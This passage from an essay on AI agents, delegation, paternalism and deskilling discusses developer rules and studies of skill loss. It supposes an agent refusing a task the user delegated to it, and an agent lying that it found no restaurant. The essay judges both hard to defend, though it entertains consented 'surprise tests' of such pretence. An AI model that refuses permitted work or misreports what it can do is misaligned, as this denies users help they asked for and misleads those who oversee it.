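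*HumanAgencyBench* uses invented users, but in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. They looked for conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, giving them value judgments that were not their own, or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. In one pattern, Claude wrote an emotionally important message in full and the user apparently sent it word for word.

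These conversations are mostly poor evidence about good decisions, because the study looked for cases where the help might have harmed the user's judgment. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a developer who relied on satisfaction scores to check whether people lose something by delegating could get the wrong answer.

### Four hard cases

An agent that controls a home's thermostat makes dozens of tiny decisions a day, and hardly anyone would gain from making them instead, although Korting's results might seem to suggest otherwise. Households do resist giving up control. In a 2016 review of 32 programmes that let power companies switch off appliances, the average participation rate was 9.4%. But those households were giving up the ability to have cooling when they wanted it, and many also distrusted their power company. A family that can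 override the agent at any time keeps that ability, which is what they care about, and asking them to choose each setting would only add a chore.

A gift for a spouse is the best example in support of premise B. If a husband has his agent choose a scarf for his wife, little money is at stake and the shop will take the scarf back. But it is a different gift from the same scarf chosen by him, because part of what he gives her is his attention. The agent cannot replace that by choosing equally well. Not everyone feels this way, and couples who buy from each other's wish lists seem content.

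The gift also shows that leaving the user only the final choice may not be enough. Suppose the agent notices that the wife has lost her favourite scarf, finds three like it and lets the husband pick one. She would have valued most that he noticed the loss himself, but the agent did that for him. For a gift, he may do better to have the idea himself and let the agent compare prices.

Maya, a user invented by Wheeler and colleagues, also hesitates when an agent offers to turn the notes in her therapy journal into a full entry. People keep such journals to work out what they feel, so an entry that Maya didn't write would not serve that purpose. The journal is therefore a weaker example of a reserved decision than it first appears, because the agent could not have done this job well.

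The journal also raises a problem of authenticity. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant biased for or against it. Those who used the assistant were more likely to write posts that matched its bias and to express similar opinions afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it. If an agent describes Maya's feelings for her, it could change what she thinks she feels, and she might never notice. She is safer choosing the words herself, even if the agent would write better.

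The hardest case is many trivial choices that add up. Suppose an agent picks the parent's lunches, her route to work, the film she watches on Friday and the order in which she answers her friends. She would not miss making any one of these choices, but after a year the agent has decided much of what she eats, sees and hears, and whom she keeps up with.

The argument that small losses accumulate works better if the value belongs to the pattern of choices than if the losses are simply added up, because the time spent choosing adds up too. At two minutes each, a hundred choices take more than three hours, and if one isn't worth its two minutes, a hundred like it aren't worth three hours. But the parent may care a great deal whether her tastes are still her own, even if she doesn't care who chose last Tuesday's film. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that for a change in values to be authentic,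 the person must at least be able to become aware of it. That is difficult when an agent makes a hundred separate choices out of her sight.

Handing back a few choices at random would do little about this. The agent could instead occasionally show her the pattern, perhaps by telling her that it has put the same two friends last for three months, and let her decide whether to change it. This still leaves a decision to her, but the decision is about how the agent chooses from then on. The weakness of this approach is that people often learn what they like from particular cases. A parent who hasn't chosen a film for a year may have little idea what to say about her taste in films.

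### Delegating as a use of autonomy

One objection is that the parent asked for a finished plan, and asking for one was itself a choice. People who hire a decorator or let a friend order dinner do not become less autonomous, and may be spending their time on things that matter more to them. Dworkin's own theory of autonomy allows for this, because it concerns whether people endorse the motives they act on. In one of his examples, Odysseus temporarily gives up control because of what he values, having his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

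Buijsman and colleagues similarly concede that a programmer who becomes less able to write code alone may lose nothing that matters if she can produce more with an AI assistant. They write that in many cases, depending on technology for one task helps people achieve their higher-level goals. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing skill in coding or mental arithmetic.

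The objection holds for most of the holiday's decisions. It is weaker when the delegation doesn't meet the two conditions of autonomy, competence and authenticity. It may fall short on competence because the parent didn't know what she was handing over. "Plan our holiday" covers hundreds of choices, and she may have forgotten that one of them was her mother's birthday dinner. It may fall short on authenticity because she delegated only because she was tired and the app offered to do everything. Delegating is also a fuller use of autonomy when she can easily take the decision back, as she could if a friend started ordering for her.

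When she delegates with full understanding, she keeps her autonomy but still does not exercise agency over the dinner. If part of the value in premise A comes from choosing, she has given that part up, as she is entitled to do. The loss gives an agent a reason to point out that the birthday dinner is among the things it is about to decide, but it does not justify insisting that she choose.

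## Whether handing a decision back is paternalism

The parent asked for a finished plan. Suppose the agent books everything except the grandmother's birthday dinner, and leaves that choice to the parent because making it would be good for her. Premise C of the agency argument is that an agent may do this even though the parent did not ask for it. People call it paternalism when a doctor or a government puts a view about someone's good ahead of that person's wishes. They usually have in mind taking a decision away, and the word less obviously fits an agent that gives one back.

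### Two definitions

Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in his entry on paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A person acts paternalistically towards someone if she interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because she believes it will serve their welfare, interests or values. Leaving something undone can count as interference. A doctor who withholds a diagnosis to spare a patient distress meets all three conditions.

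The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a broader definition in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003). They call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. Their example is the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. If she puts the fruit first because it is better for them, she is being paternalistic, although anyone can still choose the cake.

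Both definitions depend on the reason for the act. If the agent leaves the driving route to the parent so that she can spot a dangerous plan later, it does so partly for her children and other drivers. Similarly, an airline that makes its pilots fly by hand for the passengers' sake is not paternalistic towards the pilots. Defenders of the supervision argument can therefore answer part of the charge, but they must then show that other people benefit enough to justify the burden on the user. The agency argument concerns only the user's good, so the charge applies to it in full.

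### Libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein defend a kind of paternalism that they think even people who value liberty can accept. It must steer people towards what they would judge better for themselves, and it must let them easily choose something else.

They also argue that some steering is unavoidable, because the cafeteria director has to put the dishes in some order. She could choose the order at random, or choose the one that makes customers fattest, but neither seems better than trying to help them.

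An agent's developer is in a similar position when a user doesn't say who should decide. The agent must either ask about the dinner or book it, and the developer has to choose which. But the parent asked for a finished plan, while the cafeteria customers never asked for the dishes in a particular order. The claim that steering is unavoidable applies where an instruction leaves something open, and is a poor reason to depart from the instruction itself.

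### Sunstein's argument about required choice

In an *active choice*, a person is asked to choose instead of being given a default. Sunstein (2014) argued in *Choosing Not to Choose* that this can be a form of paternalism, although policymakers often favour it because it seems to avoid paternalism.

1. Some people choose not to choose.
2. That choice deserves the same respect as their other choices.
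3. Someone who insists that they choose overrides it.
4. Those who insist often do so because they think choosing is good for people.
5. Overriding a person's choice for her own good is paternalism.

The first step is true of many people. As Sunstein points out in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (2017), some pay considerable sums to have others choose for them. He also includes people who have never said they would prefer not to choose, but would say so if asked. Including them is harder to justify, since a parent who forgot about the birthday dinner has not chosen anything about it. Sunstein also surveyed people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses past purchases to predict what they want and sends it without an order. Most preferred to choose for themselves.

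Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people are not free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all their later freedom in a single act. This exception doesn't defeat the second step, since the parent who lets the agent choose a week of restaurants can take the choice back at any meal. She may have delegated carelessly, but people also choose food carelessly, and few would override those choices.

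The third step is the most doubtful for agents. Nobody can escape picking a pension fund if the government requires it, but if an agent declines to pick a restaurant, the parent still has her phone, her husband and other agents. A waiter who won't order for a customer hasn't taken away her freedom. However, the agent took on the job of planning the trip, and the parent relied on it. If it tells her at six on the evening of the birthday that it has left the dinner to her, she is worse off than if she had never used it. So whether the agent overrides her choice to delegate depends on how early it tells her and how easily she can have someone else decide.

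On the fourth step, people can require a choice for other reasons. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Active Choosing or Default Rules* that the case for a default is strong when a matter is complex and unfamiliar and people could seriously harm themselves by choosing badly. The case for active choice is stronger when people understand the matter and their situations differ. For example, an employer might ask each worker to pick a health plan because no single plan suits them all, not because the employer believes choosing is good for them. But an agent could make a reserved decision well for this particular user, so the usual reason for asking her doesn't apply. The remaining reasons are her own good or other people's safety.

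Giving a person more control can interfere with her autonomy, though someone might reject the fifth step by denying this. Delegating can itself be a use of autonomy, and an agent that makes the parent compare menus when she would rather talk to her mother has overruled her on how to spend the evening.

The argument succeeds against requiring people to choose, but it gives little reason not to offer them a choice. Sunstein makes the same distinction. He treats active choice as libertarian paternalism if people can opt out in favour of a default, and as non-libertarian paternalism if they cannot.

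Sunstein does not think paternalism is always wrong. He thinks whether it is wrong depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm from errors. If the agent would pick as good a restaurant as the parent, delegating causes no extra errors and saves her time, so if only those two factors mattered, the agent should pick. He also values learning and developing one's own preferences, and the case for leaving the restaurant choice to the parent rests on such benefits.

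### Four ways to leave the dinner to the parent

A week before the trip, the parent tells the agent to let her choose all the dinners, because she always regrets not exploring. On the third evening she is exhausted and tells it to book anything. The economist Thomas Schelling described conflicts like this in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978). People put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get out of bed to turn it off, or give a friend authority to police their smoking. They manage their later selves much as they would manage someone else, often sensibly.

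An agent that keeps to the parent's earlier instruction is like the friend with the cigarettes. By Dworkin's definition, it is not paternalistic if her earlier consent still counts, but on the third evening she has in effect withdrawn that consent. Michael Schrage, a fellow at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, applies Schelling's idea to agents with the example of a chief financial officer who tells an agent at midnight to clear seventeen open decisions, although earlier in the day she would have wanted to question the assumptions behind them. Most agents follow the user's current instruction rather than her earlier preference.

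Schrage thinks the earlier and later selves may have legitimate but competing aims, so he does not assume that the earlier one is always wiser. The tired parent may have learned in the past week that the children need an early night. Schrage proposes an "Agent Charter", written in advance, that specifies whose interests the agent represents, what it may decide alone and what it must pass back. The parent's charter could also specify how she can cancel it. For a low-stakes decision, the agent could remind her once of what she said earlier and then do as she asks, unless she had told it to hold out longer.

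**The agent offers the choice but will decide if told to.** The agent sends the user four restaurants for the birthday dinner and adds that it will pick one if she prefers. She can reply in a few seconds, so the offer hardly interferes with her. It is still paternalistic in Thaler and Sunstein's sense if its purpose is to get her to make the choice herself for her own good.

**The agent asks by default, and she can switch this off.** Every day it leaves one dinner for her to choose, until she changes a setting. This is libertarian paternalism if she would judge the arrangement better for herself and can easily end it. On Dworkin's definition it is a borderline case, because each request returns a task she had tried to hand over, without her consent. The main difference from the previous arrangement is that the questions now continue if she does nothing.

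**The agent refuses to decide** even though the user tells it to. If it refuses for her own good, this is paternalistic on both definitions, and Sunstein would call it non-libertarian. That judgment changes if the agent has a different reason or the user has consented. For example, a navigation school might use an agent that refuses to plan routes for its students, who enrolled to learn and accepted the rule.

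| Arrangement | Paternalistic on Dworkin's definition? | Paternalistic on Thaler and Sunstein's? | Can she get the agent to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked in advance | No, while her consent stands | No, if the agent is only following her instruction | Yes, on the terms she set |
| The agent offers, but will decide if told to | Hardly | Yes, mildly | Yes, at once |
| The agent asks by default | Borderline | Yes, in the libertarian form | Yes, after changing a setting |
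| The agent refuses | Yes | Yes, in the non-libertarian form | No |

The first arrangement does not depend on premise C, since the user asked for it. The premise is easy to accept for an offer. It is defensible for a default if the default burdens the user little and she knows how to end it. It is very hard to defend for a refusal to make a low-stakes decision, because any benefit to her from choosing would be small and she has plainly said she does not want it.

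### Manipulation, inertia and whose judgment counts

Critics of libertarian paternalism doubt that leaving people free to opt out is enough. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that many such policies work by exploiting flaws in how people decide. Someone who takes the fruit because it came first has not weighed any reason for taking it. She keeps all her options but loses some control over her deliberation. A seat belt law restricts people more, but it does so openly and without interfering with their judgment.

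Defenders reply that steering need not be secret. In a 2015 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care, on forms with different defaults. The defaults still influenced people who had been told about them. If disclosure doesn't ruin the effect, a developer has little excuse for hiding the steering. But the result is only partly reassuring, because it also means people can know about an influence and still be affected by it.

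Hausman and Welch's criticism has little force against an agent that asks the parent where to eat, because the question prompts her to deliberate instead of working around her judgment. The criticism has more force against a default that lasts because nobody gets round to changing it. In *Taking Liberties* (2012), Riccardo Rebonato makes this point by distinguishing choices that people can reverse in principle from those they can reverse in practice. Defaults work because people tend to leave things as they are, and the same tendency stops them from opting out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that 86% of workers at a US company took part in its pension plan when they were enrolled automatically, against 49% of those who had to sign up, although both groups were equally free to join or stay out.

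A daily question is easier to escape than an automatic pension contribution because the parent notices it every day. But if the setting that stops it is four menus deep, she may put up with it for the whole holiday. Rebonato's distinction suggests that each question should include an option to stop further questions.

The other main criticism concerns the condition that people should be better off by their own judgment. Rebonato objects that in practice the planner decides which of a person's conflicting preferences are the real ones. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden go further in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), arguing that there may be no hidden, consistent preference for the planner to find. A customer who takes whichever comes first, cake or fruit, has not necessarily made a mistake in reasoning and may have no underlying preference between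 them.

In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2018), Sunstein answers that people often know what they want and only need help getting it, as when satellite navigation takes drivers where they already meant to go. He concedes that when the steering itself creates a preference, his standard of whether people are better off by their own judgment may allow more than one answer.

Whether to choose the birthday restaurant could easily be one of those cases. The parent might gladly choose if the agent asks at breakfast but resent the same question at eleven at night, and neither response reveals what she "really" wants. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that people should have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. An agent built on that view would offer her the choice and drop the matter if she declined, without needing a theory of her true preferences.

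### Boosts

*Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, describes an alternative to steering people's choices, called a *boost*, which builds their competence to choose for themselves. For example, people often misunderstand medical risks expressed as percentages, but they understand them much better once they learn to restate them as numbers of people out of a hundred or a thousand.

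A boost teaches a competence that can last after the lesson ends, whereas a default changes behaviour only while it is in place. Boosts are also much harder to use manipulatively, because they need the person's cooperation. No one can teach the parent to estimate driving times without her noticing, and she can stop paying attention whenever she likes.

A reserved decision is a boost only if the agent is also trying to build a competence. If the agent just leaves the route blank, the parent gets practice but may learn nothing from it. The agent could try to teach her by showing her how to allow for mountain roads and stops with small children, and by later comparing her estimate with the actual time.

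Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that a nudge is likely to be more efficient than a boost when people lack the ability or motivation to learn. They consider a boost safer when a planner is unsure of people's goals, or the goals conflict, because people can use a competence for whatever they want. This answers some of Sugden's and Rebonato's worries. But the need for motivation seriously limits agents' use of boosts, since a person who asks for a finished plan has shown little sign of wanting a lesson. Boosts also suit the birthday dinner badly, because the case for letting her choose it never depended on making her a better judge of restaurants.

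### Who is the paternalist, and whether the agent may hide it

On both definitions, paternalism requires someone to act for another's good. Whether an agent has beliefs about the parent's good is disputed, but the answer matters little in practice because the developer decides how the agent behaves when users have said nothing. Much like the cafeteria director, the developer makes this choice for many people at once, in this case millions. The tests in *HumanAgencyBench* showed that changing a model's standing instructions can greatly alter how often it defers to users. The developer is therefore the paternalist for any general default, but no one is being paternalistic if the user wrote the rule herself.

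Companies that build products on a developer's model complicate the matter. Anthropic, which calls such companies "operators", allows them to stop users from changing some of Claude's behaviour. A travel company could therefore prevent its customers from turning off the daily question, perhaps to teach them about travel or perhaps to keep them in its app for longer. The parent would see the same screen in both cases, but "paternalism" would be too generous a word for the second, because the company would be acting for its own profit and not for her good.

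An agent might also leave the parent a decision without telling her why, or even that it has done so. For example, it might give her an itinerary with no dinner on Thursday. She may not notice the gap until the family is hungry, so the agent should at least point it out. It should also give the reason in a sentence. Otherwise she may assume it had no good options or lacked her permission, and she cannot object to a policy she does not know about.

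Feigning inability is worse. Suppose the agent tells her that it couldn't find a suitable restaurant when it had found six. The lie keeps her from telling the agent that she would rather it chose, and it misleads her about what the agent can do. That makes her a worse supervisor if she later has to judge its plan for crossing a mountain pass, which would undermine one of the purposes of reserved decisions. Consent could make a difference here too. A user could agree beforehand to occasional surprise tests in which the agent pretends it can't do something, much as an office agrees to unannounced fire drills.

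### What developers' published rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct statement on reliance among the documents that large AI companies now publish on how their models should behave. It says Claude should respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", so if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then fix it as the user asked. It also says Claude should attend to users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", which is hard to reconcile with pretending to be unable to make a decision.

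Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Writing it for her may not be the best help if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. By the same standard, Claude could normally give a parent a finished holiday plan, but could leave the route to her if she had mentioned wanting to get better at reading maps.

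In the October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool to their needs. On 29 October 2026 it published a revision built around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency now means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that OpenAI has added defaults for doing so. This is closer to a boost than the older aim, which was mostly about letting users have the tool the way they wanted it, and an agent could serve it by leaving a user something to do.

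That may conflict with another of the five values, faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. The parent wanted a finished plan, and the word "foundation" suggests that her request should prevail. So does OpenAI's March 2026 explanation that it wants models to follow a chain of command, including users' instructions, because it values human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and a reserved decision is a difficult case.

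Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control of very capable AI and to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, model independence and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. An agent that obeyed these rules perfectly would let the parent stop it, but it could still make all her decisions for her, including choosing every restaurant.

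### Would the user endorse it on reflection?

Anthropic's standard is attractive because it neither treats every request as final nor lets the developer's idea of a good life replace the user's. It is also very close to Thaler and Sunstein's condition that people should be better off by their own judgment, so it has the same problem of who works out what that judgment is. An agent that predicts which restaurant the parent would like would also be predicting whether she would, on reflection, approve of not having chosen for herself. If nobody checks the second prediction with her, the agent has substituted its view of her interests for her own.

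The answer may also depend on when she reflects. Before the trip, she might say that she wants to choose the dinners. After three years of letting the agent choose them, she might sincerely say that she doesn't care, but perhaps only because she has forgotten what she enjoyed about choosing. Her later view can't be dismissed, since people change their minds for good reasons, but it deserves less weight if relying on the agent produced it.

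Before she endorses relying on the agent for every route, she should also know whether she will lose the ability to judge one herself, and how much that would matter in an emergency. These are factual questions, which neither she nor the agent can settle by thinking about her values. Even if she would accept the loss, her endorsement would not cover the other people on the mountain road, whose safety may depend on her.

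If a user's reliance on an agent is acceptable only when she would endorse it on reflection, then handing back a decision she tried to delegate should meet the same test. In many small matters she would be content with either arrangement, so her actual request is the best remaining guide.

A developer can make the standard less speculative by giving users a chance to reflect for themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic released a feature that, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, helps people see what they have used AI for and how it shaped what they did. After the holiday, an agent could similarly show the parent the pattern of its choices and ask whether she wants the same next time.

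## Whether delegated decisions weaken skill

Premise 3 of the supervision argument implies that the parent's skill will fade if the agent decides everything. Researchers have tested similar predictions by giving students, programmers and doctors AI help and then measuring how well they work without it. Some groups did worse than people who never had the help, some did no worse, and a few did better.

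### Four reasons for doing worse alone

Someone who does badly without AI has not necessarily lost a skill. *Deskilling* means losing an ability through lack of practice. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for a beginner who never develops the ability. A person may also still have the ability but put in less effort, or may have lost one skill while gaining another. The table applies these possibilities to a family that has let an agent plan its drives for three years.

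| What happened | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The parent used to plan drives well and now plans them badly, even when she tries | A fall from her own earlier level that persists when she has time and a reason to try |
| Never-skilling | Her son learned to drive with an agent and never learned to plan a route | A gap between him and similar beginners who learned without one |
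| Temporary drop in effort | She could plan the drive, but glances at the map and gives up | Recovery when the stakes rise or the agent has been away for a while |
| Shift to different skills | She plans drives badly but has become quick at spotting bad plans | Tests of the new skill as well as the old one |

If the parent has only stopped trying to navigate, a closed road at dusk may be enough to make her concentrate, but concentrating won't help her son if he never learned to read a map.

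Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses a change in skill as

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀,

where *K*₀ is how well a person does something without AI at the start, and *K*₁ is how well she does it without AI after a period of use. A good measure of *K*₁ includes tests after a delay and on new problems. The quality of the work she produces with AI is a separate quantity, and it can rise while Δ*K* is zero or negative. To find the effect of the AI, researchers also need Δ*K* for similar people who worked without it. A student whose unaided score rises by five points has still lost out if her classmates gained ten.

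### Beginners who ask for answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that about fifty maths classes at a school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then sat an exam without books or laptops.

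The groups differed only in how they practiced. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would give answers if students asked. A third set had a tutor built on the same model. The researchers gave this tutor correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints instead of answers.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the unrestricted assistant than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted assistant scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks, or about 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the textbook group, so the tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve learning, despite the higher practice scores.

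The students with the unrestricted assistant did not think they had learned less or done worse. This raises a problem for Anthropic's standard that reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, because people can't consider a loss they haven't noticed.

The exam came straight after the practice and covered material the students were still learning, so the results are small-scale evidence of never-skilling and can't show whether people lose skills they already have. Shortfalls in learning can last for weeks. Fan reports a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored eleven percentage points lower.

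Experienced adults can still be beginners with a new tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a code library that was new to them. More than half had at least seven years' experience. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, those with the assistant scored about four points lower on average, out of 27, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

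The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to fix them alone. If they are right, a smoother task can teach people less. This is similar to what psychologists call "desirable difficulties", obstacles that make practice feel harder but make its results last longer.

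How the programmers used the assistant seemed to make a big difference to their quiz scores. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the high scorers may simply have been keener to learn.

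### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, in sessions of about 15 minutes. Participants worked through problems either alone or with an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem.

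| Task | People recruited | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could pass that check by copying answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

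In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the assistant. The groups had performed similarly beforehand, but again they chose how to use the AI.

The skipped problems suggest that people who had used AI help tried less hard, but effort doesn't seem to explain the whole result. On the problems they attempted, they got about 71% right in the first experiment, compared with 83% for the others, and about 79% compared with 83% in the second. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and they had also had less practice, since the others had just worked through eleven or twelve problems unaided.

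Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off within the hour. Participants also had no financial reason to persist, because they were paid the same however many problems they solved. A parent deciding whether to take her children over a mountain pass has a much stronger reason to try.

### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but only on some days.

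In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The study compared the same doctors at two times and had no group that went without AI throughout, so something else may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully remove. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

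If the AI did cause the drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall points to "a genuine change in behavior". An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking it. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly without AI.

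Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change from before to after in either group, so they detected neither lasting harm nor lasting learning.

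The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make it a temporary drop rather than deskilling. But the experienced doctors in their study found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The estimate for that group is also too imprecise to rule out a fall to about 23%, nearly as low as in Poland. Among the less experienced doctors, skill gained from two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

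The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of someone who keeps an agent and occasionally decides something herself. Their results are also discouraging for reserved decisions, because if the drop was real, regular practice did not prevent it. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it, far more practice than a parent would get by planning one drive in three.

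Airline pilots have long handed work to machines. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

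The researchers had no measurements from before the pilots began flying automated aircraft, so the results don't prove a decline. The thinking tasks may always have been harder. The results do suggest that practising one part of a job may not maintain skill at the other parts. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot. A pilot who follows that advice by steering manually along a route the computer has planned gets little practice at navigating. Similarly, the parent gets little practice at navigating if she drives every day along routes the agent has chosen.

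### People who keep what they learned

The main workplace evidence that AI can instead build skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at one company. Tsipursky (2026) summarises the study in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Workers given an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most. When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it kept some of their improvement. They seem to have learned good ways of talking to customers from its suggestions.

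The outages were accidents at a single firm, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised test of what workers remember. Gains also don't persist in every job. In a study by Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost the extra ability when they no longer had the AI.

Tsipursky suggests that the support workers learned because they revised the suggested reply, saw how the customer reacted and then handled the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, beginners can learn something even when they do little more than approve an agent's suggestions, provided they read what they approve and find out how it turned out.

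Recent trials of AI tutoring also give mixed results. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which some of the 211 participants had access to an assistant. On a supervised test without the assistant, this group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and they kept most of that gain a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access.

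*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on maths practice in which students had to answer three questions in a row correctly. That rule alone did not improve results on a later test. Scores rose when the researchers added AI help, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly confined to the kind of exercise the students had practised. The help seemed to work by getting students back on track after a mistake.

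Two other trials in Fan's review tested AI that responds to a person's own work. In a randomised trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), a group that practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of feedback over a semester. Students' odds of revising their work were nearly three times as high when the AI told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. So leaving people to think for themselves doesn't guarantee that they will, particularly if they are new to the subject.

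### Results from older models

Several of these results come from studies of AI that is now well out of date. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the solutions to the practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The company in the customer-support study adopted its assistant before ChatGPT existed, and Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which is also several generations old.

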